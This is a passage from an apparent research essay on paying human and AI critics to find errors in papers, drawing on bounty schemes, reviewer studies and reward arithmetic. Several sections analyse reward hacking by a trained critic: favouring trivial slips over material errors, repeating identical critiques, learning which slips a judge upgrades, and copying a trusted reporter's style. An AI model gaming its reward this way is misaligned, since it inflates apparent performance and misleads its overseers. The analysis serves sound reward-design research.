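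The list sorts some errors by cause and others by effect, so a serious error can earn a small reward. The recall misprint in the walking paper is a typo, but it removes the only evidence for the headline claim. Under a literal reading of the list, finding it earns a beer, because the €400 is for coding errors. Arslan was presumably thinking of spelling mistakes and would pay more for this one, but a program that applied the list as written would award only the beer.

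### The ERROR programme

In February 2024 Arslan, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey started a larger scheme called ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research). It has a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs over four years, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page. The team picks influential psychology papers, asks the authors for permission, and pays a reviewer to go through the data, code and text.

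According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the severity of the errors found. The largest bonuses are for errors that lead to, for example, a retraction or a major correction. (Horizons' *Mistakes for sale* (2024) puts the reward for finding a mistake at 250 to 2,000 francs.) Authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

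The team plans to review 100 papers. Paying reviewers the full fee and the top bonus for every paper would cost 375,000 francs, 50% more than the whole budget. The team can afford these prices only if most of the papers have no serious errors.

The ERROR team decides how severe the errors are after reading the reviewer's report and the authors' reply. Neither side can be trusted with the grading, because the reviewer gains from a verdict of "major" and the authors gain from "minor". Errors are minor if none of them affects the paper's core conclusions. The team then publishes the report and asks the authors to acknowledge the errors in future discussions of the paper.

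The first review, published in May 2024, was of a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel that included a survey of earlier studies. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that the reviewer, Russell Poldrack, found a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked studies and some miscopied values, none of which affected the results. Poldrack had checked only a tenth of the surveyed studies, so Wessel had trainees recheck them all. The trainees found more mistakes and introduced some new ones. The journal's editor decided no correction was needed.

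The later *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* shows what the "minor" grade covers. It lists rounding problems, some differently calculated effect sizes and a misprinted number of degrees of freedom, the kind of error that statcheck looks for. The reviewer also had to repair the analysis code before it would run, and the authors agreed to post a working version. The review changed no conclusion, but working code benefits later researchers.

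The *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* covers a study that used machine learning to predict who would be attracted to whom. Some of the study's errors are trivial, such as reporting 38 predictors instead of 40, or 1.30% instead of 1.34%. One potentially serious criticism is that the authors measured the accuracy of some predictions in a way that probably made them look too good. According to the report, this might have changed readers' conclusions if the paper had contained only those figures. But the authors also tested their models on a separate sample, and those results supported the same conclusions. The flaw therefore counted as minor, though a reviewer who looked only at the flawed analysis would have missed the reason.

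In July 2025 Elson wrote in a letter, which the statistician Andrew Gelman posted as *The ERROR project*, that the team had published four reviews. One of them had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. At an even pace towards 100 reviews, the team would have published about 35 by then.

By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review for only 17 of them. *ERЯOR* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues) lists a robust estimate of how common errors are as one of the programme's two main goals. Such an estimate will be difficult to get from volunteers, because authors who expect a clean result have more reason to agree. Many authors also can't take part because their data are lost or they aren't allowed to share them.

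Reviewers are scarce too. Hussey told Nature that they may need more technical knowledge than the authors and must have no conflict of interest. Many of those who qualify are doctoral students or postdocs, who risk their careers by casting doubt on a senior researcher's work.

It's hard to learn much about graded pay from this shortage. Every reviewer works under the same graded scale, so there is no group on a flat fee to compare them with, and reviewers may be scarce because the fee is too low. Grading could also make recruitment harder, since the largest bonus is for the finding most likely to anger a senior colleague. These recruitment problems don't apply to an AI critic, which has no career to protect and reads whatever paper it is given. For AI critics, we need to know whether graded pay changes what a reviewer looks for after agreeing to do the work, and four reviews are too few to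 show that.

A commenter on Gelman's blog asked whether an author could plant an error, tip off a friend and split the bounty. Arslan replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson added that the author would have to wait for the paper to become influential and would gain only a few thousand francs.

### Materiality in auditing

Auditors call an error in a company's accounts material if correcting it would probably change the judgement of a reasonable person who relies on the accounts. The definition of a material error in a paper is similar, but refers to the author's claims instead of the reader's judgement.

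A common rule of thumb is that an error of less than 5%, usually of profit, is immaterial. In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the accounts of listed companies, warned against relying on that number alone. Their Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 accepts 5% as a starting point but lists circumstances in which a smaller error may be material, such as when it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, conceals the breach of a loan condition, or raises the managers' pay.

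Suppose a company with sales of $500 million reports a profit of $1 million but left out $1.5 million of costs, so it actually lost $0.5 million. The error is 0.3% of sales but 150% of the reported profit. Any error that turns a loss into a profit is at least as large as the profit it creates, so the 5% rule can miss such an error only if the auditor measures it against something bigger, such as sales or assets.

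The forecast case is closer to a p-value that crosses .05. If analysts expect a profit of $100 million and a company that earned $99 million reports $101 million, the error is about 2% of profit, so it passes the 5% rule. The company is worth almost the same at either figure, and the evidence is almost as strong at .051 as at .049, but investors react to a missed forecast as journals do to a missed threshold.

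The comparison fails when a program applies the .05 line to every result in a paper. A company has one overall profit figure that everyone looks at, whereas a paper's claims may depend on only one or two of its many test results. An error that moves the walking paper's recall test across the .05 line is like one that turns a company's loss into a profit. If no claim depends on the test, the error is more like one that turns a loss into a profit at one small branch. The SEC staff make the same distinction, since they single out an error in one part of a business if the company has described that part as important.

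They also don't treat a crossed line as proof. It is a reason to examine the error more closely, and the auditor still has to judge whether a reasonable investor would care. Other parts of the bulletin have no equivalent in a p-value check:

- Auditors must consider errors together as well as one at a time, because several small ones in the same direction can add up.
- An error in something the company can measure exactly is harder to excuse than one in an estimate.
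- Intent can be evidence of materiality. Managers who misstate a small amount on purpose presumably believe that investors will care about it. The same could be said of an author who knowingly reports .06 as "below .05".

### What happened when Google raised its top prices

Software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for the most important targets in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the least important targets unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

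Wang and colleagues counted 957 distinct flaws that Google's engineers had confirmed, and classified them in three ways. The tier describes the target, and Tier 0 covers systems where a flaw would have global impact. Severity describes how damaging the attack is. Google's reviewers mark exceptionally good reports as high merit. Some of the figures below are calculated from the totals and differences that Wang and colleagues give.

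| Confirmed flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 37 | about 50 | |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1% to 7% |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 4% to 12% |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 28% to 33% (not significant) |

The rate at which hunters found flaws in the most important targets rose tenfold, though the numbers were small, going from six in 18 months to 20 in six months. The number of severe flaws also rose, but roughly in line with the total. This fits the idea that the hunters searched where rewards had increased most, since Google's price table has a column for each tier of target. They found flaws in the lowest tier no less often than before, even though the rewards for those had stayed the same.

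Wang and colleagues found that the number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. People who were in the programme before the change did not drive the rise in the total, but they found more Tier 0 flaws and wrote more high-merit reports after it. The new prices seem to have redirected their effort. This second result is more useful for training a critic, because a critic doesn't choose whether to take part, so a reward can affect only what it looks for.

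These results call for caution, partly because most of the team worked at Google and had only six months of data after the change. In October 2024 Google also launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud products, which brought extra publicity. Without the cloud flaws, the rise in the total disappears, but the rises in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remain. Average payments can also change for other reasons. In two Google programmes that had not changed their prices, the average payment per flaw rose by 76% over the same period.

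The main limitation of this evidence for choosing between equal and graded rewards is that Google made the scale steeper and offered more money overall at the same time. Hunters might also have found more Tier 0 flaws if Google had tripled every price. To separate the two effects, a company would have to raise the top prices and cut the bottom ones, keeping the total the same.

### The cost of reports that are wrong

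Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed flaws, so we can't tell from their results whether the higher prices also attracted more false alarms. Most reports to Google lead to no confirmed flaw, and someone has to read them all. AI has made this worse, because a model can write a plausible report of a nonexistent flaw in seconds, and an engineer may need hours to disprove it.

GitHub (2026), the software-hosting company, restructured its bounty partly to reduce this noise. It now has a permanent invitation-only programme for researchers with a record of good reports, and pays them $1,000 for a low-severity flaw and $30,000 or more for a critical one. The steep scale discourages researchers from spending time on trivial flaws, and the invitation requirement keeps out people who send in guesses.

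HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, puts a price on bad reports. Its scale, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, reproduce, changes the sender's reputation score according to how a company closes the report:

| Outcome | Meaning | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | A real flaw, which the company fixed | +7 |
| Informative | Useful information, but no action needed | 0 |
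| Not applicable | No valid flaw that the company can reproduce | −5 |
| Spam | No legitimate security content | −10 |

"Informative" is roughly equivalent to a slip, and it neither earns nor loses points. A false alarm loses five points. If a report will end up as either "resolved" or "not applicable", sending it gains points on average only when the chance of "resolved" is above 5/12, or about 42%. Arslan's list and ERROR's scale include no such penalty. They need one less because ERROR chooses its reviewers and Arslan has one set of papers to defend. The need is greater with an AI critic, which can produce false alarms with almost no effort.

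A company could use a model to filter out bad reports before an engineer sees them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public, 1,400 of which companies had rejected as invalid. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 91% of the valid reports in the test set but caught only 28% of the invalid ones. The DeepSeek model caught 44%. GPT-5's overall accuracy was 82%, whereas accepting every report would have scored 86%.

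A filter like this would do worse where most reports are invalid. If 80 out of 100 reports were invalid and GPT-5 accepted valid and invalid reports at the same rates as before, it would accept about 58 of the invalid reports and 18 of the 20 valid ones. Three quarters of the reports that reached the engineers would still be invalid. If a model that accepted invalid reports at this rate were used to reward a critic, the critic would earn points for most of its false alarms.

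Companies label some true reports "invalid", either because the flaw has too little impact or because it lies outside the systems that the bounty covers. One website did reveal the location of a file on its server, for example, but the company had not included that site in its bounty. The 28% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 believed 72% of the false claims, because the test doesn't separate a model's failure to spot an untrue claim from its failure to guess what a company cares about.

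Much of the problem does seem to be the second kind. For each of the reports about leaked information, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 up to three similar past reports, with the reason for any rejection. It then caught 86% of the invalid reports, up from 29%, and still accepted 89% of the valid ones. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help, but no model can work out a company's priorities from the text of a report alone.

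The human verdicts were not entirely consistent either. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the person with the higher reputation got the better outcome, and in 25% the person with the lower one did. For example, two people reported the same weakness to different organisations, with nearly identical demonstrations. One reporter had a reputation of 8,342, and the company fixed the weakness. The other had a reputation of 44, and the project closed the report as "informative". The weakness may have been more dangerous on one site than on the other. A trainer who used such verdicts as severity grades would need to know whether reputation or danger explained the difference, because a critic can learn to imitate a trusted reporter's style without finding more serious flaws.

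## Whether people and models agree on which errors matter, and which they find

To reward a critic more for finding serious errors, a trainer needs a person or a model to judge which errors are serious. A model's grades should match those of experts in the field, but those experts may disagree with each other. A critic is rewarded only for the errors it finds, and the errors that models find most easily may not be the ones that matter.

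### A checker's grades against its makers' grades

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries. A second copy rechecks each mistake, discards apparent false alarms and labels some of the rest as potentially substantive.

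The checker reported 4.7 mistakes per paper on average, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. It reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in only 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers.

To test the checker, the team reviewed all 316 of its reports on 60 papers in which it had flagged a potentially substantive mistake. They confirmed 263 (83%) as real mistakes and graded each one themselves.

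| | People: substantive | People: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Model: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

The model and the people gave the same grade to 62 + 163 = 225 of the 263 mistakes, or 86%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because both called most mistakes minor. If the model had assigned its 76 "substantive" labels at random, about 76 × 86 / 263 = 25 of them would have gone to the 86 mistakes that people called substantive. Both would also have called about 126 mistakes minor. Chance alone would therefore produce 151 matches, or 57%.

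Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It is the share of the possible improvement over luck that the two graders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.856 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) = 0.66.

A κ of 1 means the graders always agree, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

The direction of the disagreements also matters for training. Of the 86 mistakes that people called substantive, the model labeled 24 minor (28%), so a critic rewarded according to these labels would get too little credit for finding those 24. Of the 76 mistakes that the model called substantive, people called 14 minor (18%).

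Agreement might be lower on other papers. Bianchi and colleagues tested only papers in which the model had labelled at least one mistake "substantive". In the remaining papers it had called every mistake minor, so any serious mistake it listed there would add to the disagreements. The human graders had also built the checker and written the definition, but they report that they sometimes disagreed among themselves, and they advise caution about the exact counts of substantive mistakes.

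Their definition is also broader than that of a material error. A mistake is substantive if it could change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Both the model and the human grader called this substantive because it could mislead readers, but it is a slip unless one of the paper's claims depends on the size of the dataset. A faulty proof step in another paper got the same label, although it invalidated three of that paper's four main theoretical results.

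One disagreement shows how hard the grading can be. A paper wrongly states that the product of two covariance matrices is always positive semidefinite, roughly the matrix version of "not negative". The human grader rated the mistake substantive, and the model rated it minor. The model noted in its explanation that the determinant of the product still equals the product of the determinants. The mistake is harmless if the paper's argument needs only that fact, but checking this requires following the proof past the faulty line.

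Bianchi and colleagues suggest another sign of severity, which is how hard a mistake is to fix. The checker also proposes corrections, and for 33 of 240 confirmed mistakes it answered "No immediate fix", usually because the repair would have meant rewriting much of the paper. This test might identify broken proofs, but it would miss the recall misprint in the walking paper, because swapping two digits fixes the misprint even though the correction removes the paper's finding.

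### Experts agree on what is correct more than on what matters

People don't always agree with each other about severity either. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' referees, and the rest came from AI agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

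The scientists rated each criticism in three steps. They first decided whether its main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated it significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether it came with enough evidence. A criticism with the top rating at every step counts as "fully positive". For each paper, the scientists also named the best and the worst human referee.

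| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best referee, but its correct points mattered more. Its overall score of 60.0% was significantly higher than the referee's 48.2% (p = .009). The other two models' scores did not differ significantly from the best referee's.

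The cap on the length of AI reviews may have helped the models. Each AI review could contain at most five points, in order of importance, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Having to leave out smaller points raises a reviewer's share of significant ones, though Kim and colleagues describe the cap as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. It would be fairer to compare the AI reviews with each referee's five most important points.

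For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms independently.

| Question | Criticisms rated twice | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 |

Agreement on correctness is 86%, the same as for the GPT-5 checker, but κ is only 0.28 here, compared with 0.66 for the checker, because the scientists rated most criticisms as correct. Two people giving ratings at random in those proportions would already agree about 80% of the time, so even a few disagreements lower κ a lot. Kim and colleagues therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings. It is 0.82 for correctness but only 0.44 for significance. The low figure for significance reflects real disagreement, since the scientists gave different ratings to two criticisms in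 five.

When Claude Opus 4.7 rated the criticisms, it agreed with the experts 87.9% of the time on correctness and 56.7% on significance, close to the rates between two experts. So a severity grade from a good model is about as reliable as one from a second expert, though neither is very reliable for a single criticism.

A trainer can tolerate a lot of random disagreement, because it tends to average out over thousands of graded criticisms, but the critic will learn a consistent bias. Kim and colleagues found signs of such a bias in the scientists' written comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI treated normal practice in a field as a fault. Another 46 said its demands were too harsh or outside the scope of the paper. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for giving too little detail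 about its curve fitting for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them.

Reviewers who inflate minor issues also scored highest on significance, probably partly because the scientists rated significance only for criticisms they had already accepted as correct. Kim and colleagues trace most of the incorrect criticisms to three faults, one of which is inflating minor issues. Many inflated criticisms would therefore have lowered a model's correctness score without counting toward its average for significance.

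A single AI reviewer in the study raised 27% of the points that a given referee had raised, about as many as another referee did (26%). It found 36% of the fully positive points, and the three AI reviewers together found 59% of them. In this sense, the models were more likely to find the criticisms that experts valued.

Kim and colleagues have since turned the ratings into an automatic test, PeerReview Bench, with a model as judge. With a limit of five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% and a recall of 27%. When they raised the limit to 15, GPT-5.4 wrote about twice as many criticisms, its recall rose to 42% and its precision was 95%, so the tighter limit had been excluding good criticisms.

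### A trial in which the total hid the difference

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that counted major and minor errors separately. The 288 researchers worked in 103 teams, and each team spent up to seven hours on a published social-science paper. The teams had to reproduce some of the paper's results, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further checks. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

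| Errors found per team | Minor | Major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| AI-assisted | 1.40 | 0.74 | 2.14 |
| AI-led | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

The AI-assisted teams found 79% as many errors as the human-only teams, but only 44% as many major errors. They averaged 0.96 fewer major errors per team and 0.40 more minor ones, so the extra minor errors partly offset the missing major ones when all errors count equally. If a critic changed in the same way during training, it would appear to have become only a little worse on that count.

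The evidence is stronger for the loss of major errors than for the gain in minor ones. The difference in major errors had a p-value of .049 in the simple comparison and .006 after adjusting for differences between teams and events. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance (p = .44).

Brodeur and colleagues called an error major if it could in theory affect the claims under test, for example by altering a variable in the analysis, even if nobody had shown that correcting it made a difference. Some of the major errors were therefore probably slips that didn't change the claims, as were many of the wrong values that other teams found when they recalculated results in psychology papers.

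The gap arose because the AI-led teams missed more errors. The three groups reported similar numbers of false alarms. All the groups missed many errors, however, and the average team failed to find 85% of those the organisers knew about.

The trial ran in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. In focus groups, members of the AI-led teams described hallucinated reasoning, limits on how much text ChatGPT could handle at once, and long rounds of debugging. Coding agents that run and debug programs on their own have since become common. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tests two of them, Claude Code and Codex, on reproducing published results, which was the first of the trial's three tasks.

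### Which planted errors models catch

In the audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026), Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, then had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review the papers. Both models are well behind the current leaders. The table shows how often they caught three of the error types when they had only the text.

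| Kind of error | Example | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)" | 67% | 28% |
| Number that conflicts with the results | A speed-up of 2.25 times becomes 2.5 | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | Accuracy "improves with depth" becomes "degrades with depth" | 0% | 0% |

A reviewer can spot the statistical error within one sentence, because a p-value of .08 contradicts the word "significantly". To catch a reversed trend, the reviewer has to compare a sentence with a table elsewhere in the paper. These models were best at the errors that were easiest to see, although a reversed trend can easily be more damaging than a statistical error.

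Another possible explanation for Pixtral-Large's higher scores is that the same model proposed the errors and judged whether each review had caught them. A human check of 63 of its judgements found 92% agreement. Adding an instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures raised overall detection from 12.1% to 22.2%.

Newer models catch far more errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The team's own tool, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and looks up cited papers, did best on the astrophysics papers, finding 71% of the errors. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81%. For numerical errors alone, the best rate was 91% in both fields.

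Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors when a one-sentence prompt asked for a referee report, and 61% when the prompt was long and detailed. It wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check the papers with the long prompt and none with the short one, although it was able to write them in both cases.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels, "subtle", "clear" and "blatant", and nearly all the systems caught more of the blatant ones. The levels depend largely on how conspicuous an error is. For example, a list of percentages that adds up to more than 100 is blatant, but it may not change any claim. The result therefore doesn't show that the models look for the errors that matter. The same caution applies to the Contradiction Benchmark, where detection fell with distance from a main claim.

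The team also ran the systems on clean copies of the papers to count false alarms. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of complaint. Among the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those about machine-learning papers. Only 3% of general complaints, such as a mismatch between methods and results, were false. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical complaints, so some of the 67% may be its mistakes. These rates are a reason to check mathematical complaints before rewarding a critic for them, even if they seem the safest kind to reward.

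Planted errors can also be invalid. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 of its planted errors, in which 33 were judged valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. The benchmark counts the last two as misses even when a reviewer correctly ignores them.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. All the systems together found 93. The systems that found more errors generally also wrote more comments. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors and wrote 512 comments, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and wrote 227. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were correct, or weight the errors by importance, so these counts can't show which system would be more useful to an author.

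All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis) and the authors' statement that they had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and published the one that worked, which would cast doubt on every p-value in the paper. But the deletion doesn't make any numbers in the paper conflict, so rewarding a critic only for finding inconsistencies wouldn't train it to look for such deletions.

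## Equal or graded reward: the arithmetic and the arguments

A critic can put only limited effort into each paper, and training pushes it to use that effort in whatever way gets the most reward. We can therefore use arithmetic to help choose between equal and graded reward.

### Four rules as formulas

Suppose a judge (a program, a model or a person) sorts a critic's list into s slips, m material errors and f false alarms. The critic earns one point for each material error and loses c points for each false alarm.

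| Rule | Reward for the list |
|---|---|
| Equal: one point per true error | s + m − cf |
| Threshold: points for material errors only | m − cf |
| Weighted: a slip earns w | ws + m − cf |
| Capped: slips earn at most K in total | min(ws, K) + m − cf |

The weighted rule becomes the equal rule when w = 1 and the threshold rule when w = 0. A scale with more grades has more weights. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models that review code, gives a critical finding a weight of 4, a high one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. *PRISM* gives a critical flaw a weight of 2 and a minor one a weight of 1. The lowest grade has an eighth of the weight of the highest on the first scale and half on the second. Both scales are for evaluating reviewers, not training them.

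The threshold rule needs a defined threshold. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) sorts critiques into essential, recommended and minor. A critique is essential if a major claim is unsupported until the authors address it, and recommended if the core contribution holds even without a response. A threshold between those two grades would nearly match the line between material errors and slips, but not exactly, because a critique is also essential if the paper doesn't deserve acceptance without a response to it.

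A cap on a critic's reward should apply only to slips. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), a model deducts 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 points for each minor, moderate or severe flaw in a chatbot's answer, up to a total of 0.15. Three minor flaws therefore lower the score as much as one severe flaw. That suits the method's purpose, which is to stop one grader from outweighing three others. But if the same rule rewarded a critic, three slips would earn the maximum, and the critic would gain nothing by looking for anything worse.

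The penalty for false alarms affects slips and material errors differently. If a point would earn v when true, and the critic gives it a probability p of being true, reporting it pays only when

p > c / (v + c).

With c = 1, the critic should report a suspected material error when it is more than 50% sure, and a slip worth 0.1 only when it is more than 91% sure. It should never report a slip worth nothing. A developer who wants the same cut-off for material errors and slips could make the penalty proportional to the value the critic claims for each reported error.

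### Sweeping and digging

In this invented example, a critic can read papers in one of two ways. Sweeping means checking every number quickly, which finds six slips per paper and no material errors. Digging means following the main argument closely, which finds one slip per paper and, in half of the papers, a material error. The example leaves out false alarms for now.

Under equal reward, sweeping earns 6 points per paper and digging earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Training would therefore produce a critic that sweeps. Under the weighted rule, sweeping earns 6w and digging earns w + 0.5, so digging wins only if

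5w < 0.5, or w < 0.1.

In general, w must be smaller than the number of extra material errors that digging finds divided by the number of extra slips that sweeping finds. If digging found a material error in only one paper in ten, w would have to be below 0.02. Both scales above set the reward for the lowest grade at more than 0.1 of the reward for the top grade, which is too much. Arslan also pays too much, an eighth of the top price, for a coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion, but pays only a fortieth for one that changes a number in the supplement.

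Penalizing false alarms doesn't fix the problem with equal reward. Suppose sweeping also produces three false alarms per paper and digging produces one. Digging then scores higher only if the penalty for each false alarm is more than 2.25 points. Even then, a sweeping critic could drop its doubtful items and keep the six slips. Limiting the length of the list doesn't fix the problem either. With a limit of two items, sweeping earns 2 points and digging earns 1.5, and with a limit of one they tie.

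Capping the reward for slips works better. If a critic earns a full point for the first slip and nothing for further slips (w = 1, K = 1), it gets 1 point for sweeping and 1.5 for digging.

Something close to sweeping has happened in practice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to criticise answers and first rewarded it for recall, the share of people's points that its critiques covered. The model wrote an excessive number of critiques. When the researchers switched to F1 and trained for longer, it repeated identical critiques, and they had to tell the judge to check for repetition.

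Small weights also have a problem that doesn't show up in averages over many papers. Suppose half of the papers contain a material error and half don't. In the papers without one, sweeping earns 6w and digging earns w, so sweeping wins however small w is. Some training algorithms, such as *ExecuCritic* (2026), a method for training models that write code, divide each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so a gap of 0.05 points counts about as much as a gap of 5. The papers without a material error would then push the critic towards sweeping about as hard as the others push it towards digging. Ryu and colleagues instead divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of papers, so small gaps still count for less than large ones.

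### When the judge makes mistakes

All this assumes that the judge can tell a slip from a material error. Suppose slips earn nothing, but the judge mistakes a fraction u of them for material errors. Sweeping then earns 6u on average and digging earns u + 0.5, so digging loses its advantage at u = 0.1. This is the same figure as before because a slip that earns a full point one time in ten earns the same on average as one that always earns a tenth of a point.

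The comparison of grades by Bianchi and colleagues gives an idea of how often a real judge makes such mistakes. GPT-5 upgraded 14 of the 177 mistakes that people called minor (7.9%) and missed 24 of the 86 that people called substantive (27.9%). At those rates,

sweeping earns 6 × 0.079 = 0.47,

digging earns 0.079 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.279) = 0.44.

The table applies the same rates to the other rules.

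| Rule | Sweeping, perfect judge | Digging, perfect judge | Sweeping, judge with errors | Digging, judge with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Weighted, w = 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.86 | 0.70 |
| Weighted, w = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Capped, w = 1 and K = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.37 |

With judge errors included, sweeping beats digging under every rule in the table, though only narrowly under the threshold and capped rules. The threshold result is effectively a tie, because digging would win if the upgrade rate were below 7.2%, and the true rate, estimated from only 177 mistakes, could be anywhere from about 5% to 13%.

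The calculation also treats the human labels as correct, although the labelers had built the checker and used a broad definition of "substantive". It assumes that the rates would be the same for errors found by a critic in training, and that the critic's wording doesn't influence the judge. A newer model might make fewer mistakes than GPT-5. The numbers for sweeping and digging are invented, so the table shows how sensitive the rules are, not whether a real critic would sweep or dig.

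Each extra percentage point of upgraded slips moves the comparison 0.05 points towards sweeping, while each extra percentage point of missed material errors moves it only 0.005. A developer should therefore prefer a judge that is strict about which errors count as material. A judge that upgraded 3% of slips and missed half of all material errors would give sweeping 0.18 points and digging 0.28.

Research on noisy rewards can look more reassuring than this, but it mostly concerns single answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, when a grader marks each answer right or wrong, the direction of learning depends on the sign of

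J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

For GPT-5's severity grades, J = 1 − 0.079 − 0.279 = 0.64, which is well above zero. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models that learned to write code from noisy test results scored 0.89 when both error rates were 5%, and still scored 0.87 when both were 30%. A critic that submits one point per paper might be just as robust. A critic that submits a list has several chances per paper to benefit from the judge's mistakes, and one that sweeps has six.

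The upgrade rate may also rise during training, because the critic can learn which slips the judge tends to upgrade. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this drift makes a model worse while its reward goes up. Their condition compares what the model gains from passing the check more often with what it loses as wrong answers make up more of the passes. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of a critic's points as material, and 10% of those accepted are slips. Later it accepts 50%, and 40% of those are slips. The reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.50, but the share of all points correctly accepted as material has fallen from 0.36 to 0.30.

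Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, however complete, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Their proofs assume a judge that never rejects a right answer, but GPT-5 missed 28% of errors. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers and using the true labels to correct the training. In their test on a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend. To audit a critic, an expert could regrade a sample of the errors that the judge called material, or recalculate the results that depend on them.

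### The case for equal reward

Slips such as the age misprint are objectively checkable, whereas larger complaints take longer to settle. *RbtAct* (2026), a study of how authors respond to reviews, found that they revised their papers for 71.6% of points about writing and presentation, but for only 50.7% of points about experiments, theory and similar matters. (It used the topic of each point as a rough measure of severity.)

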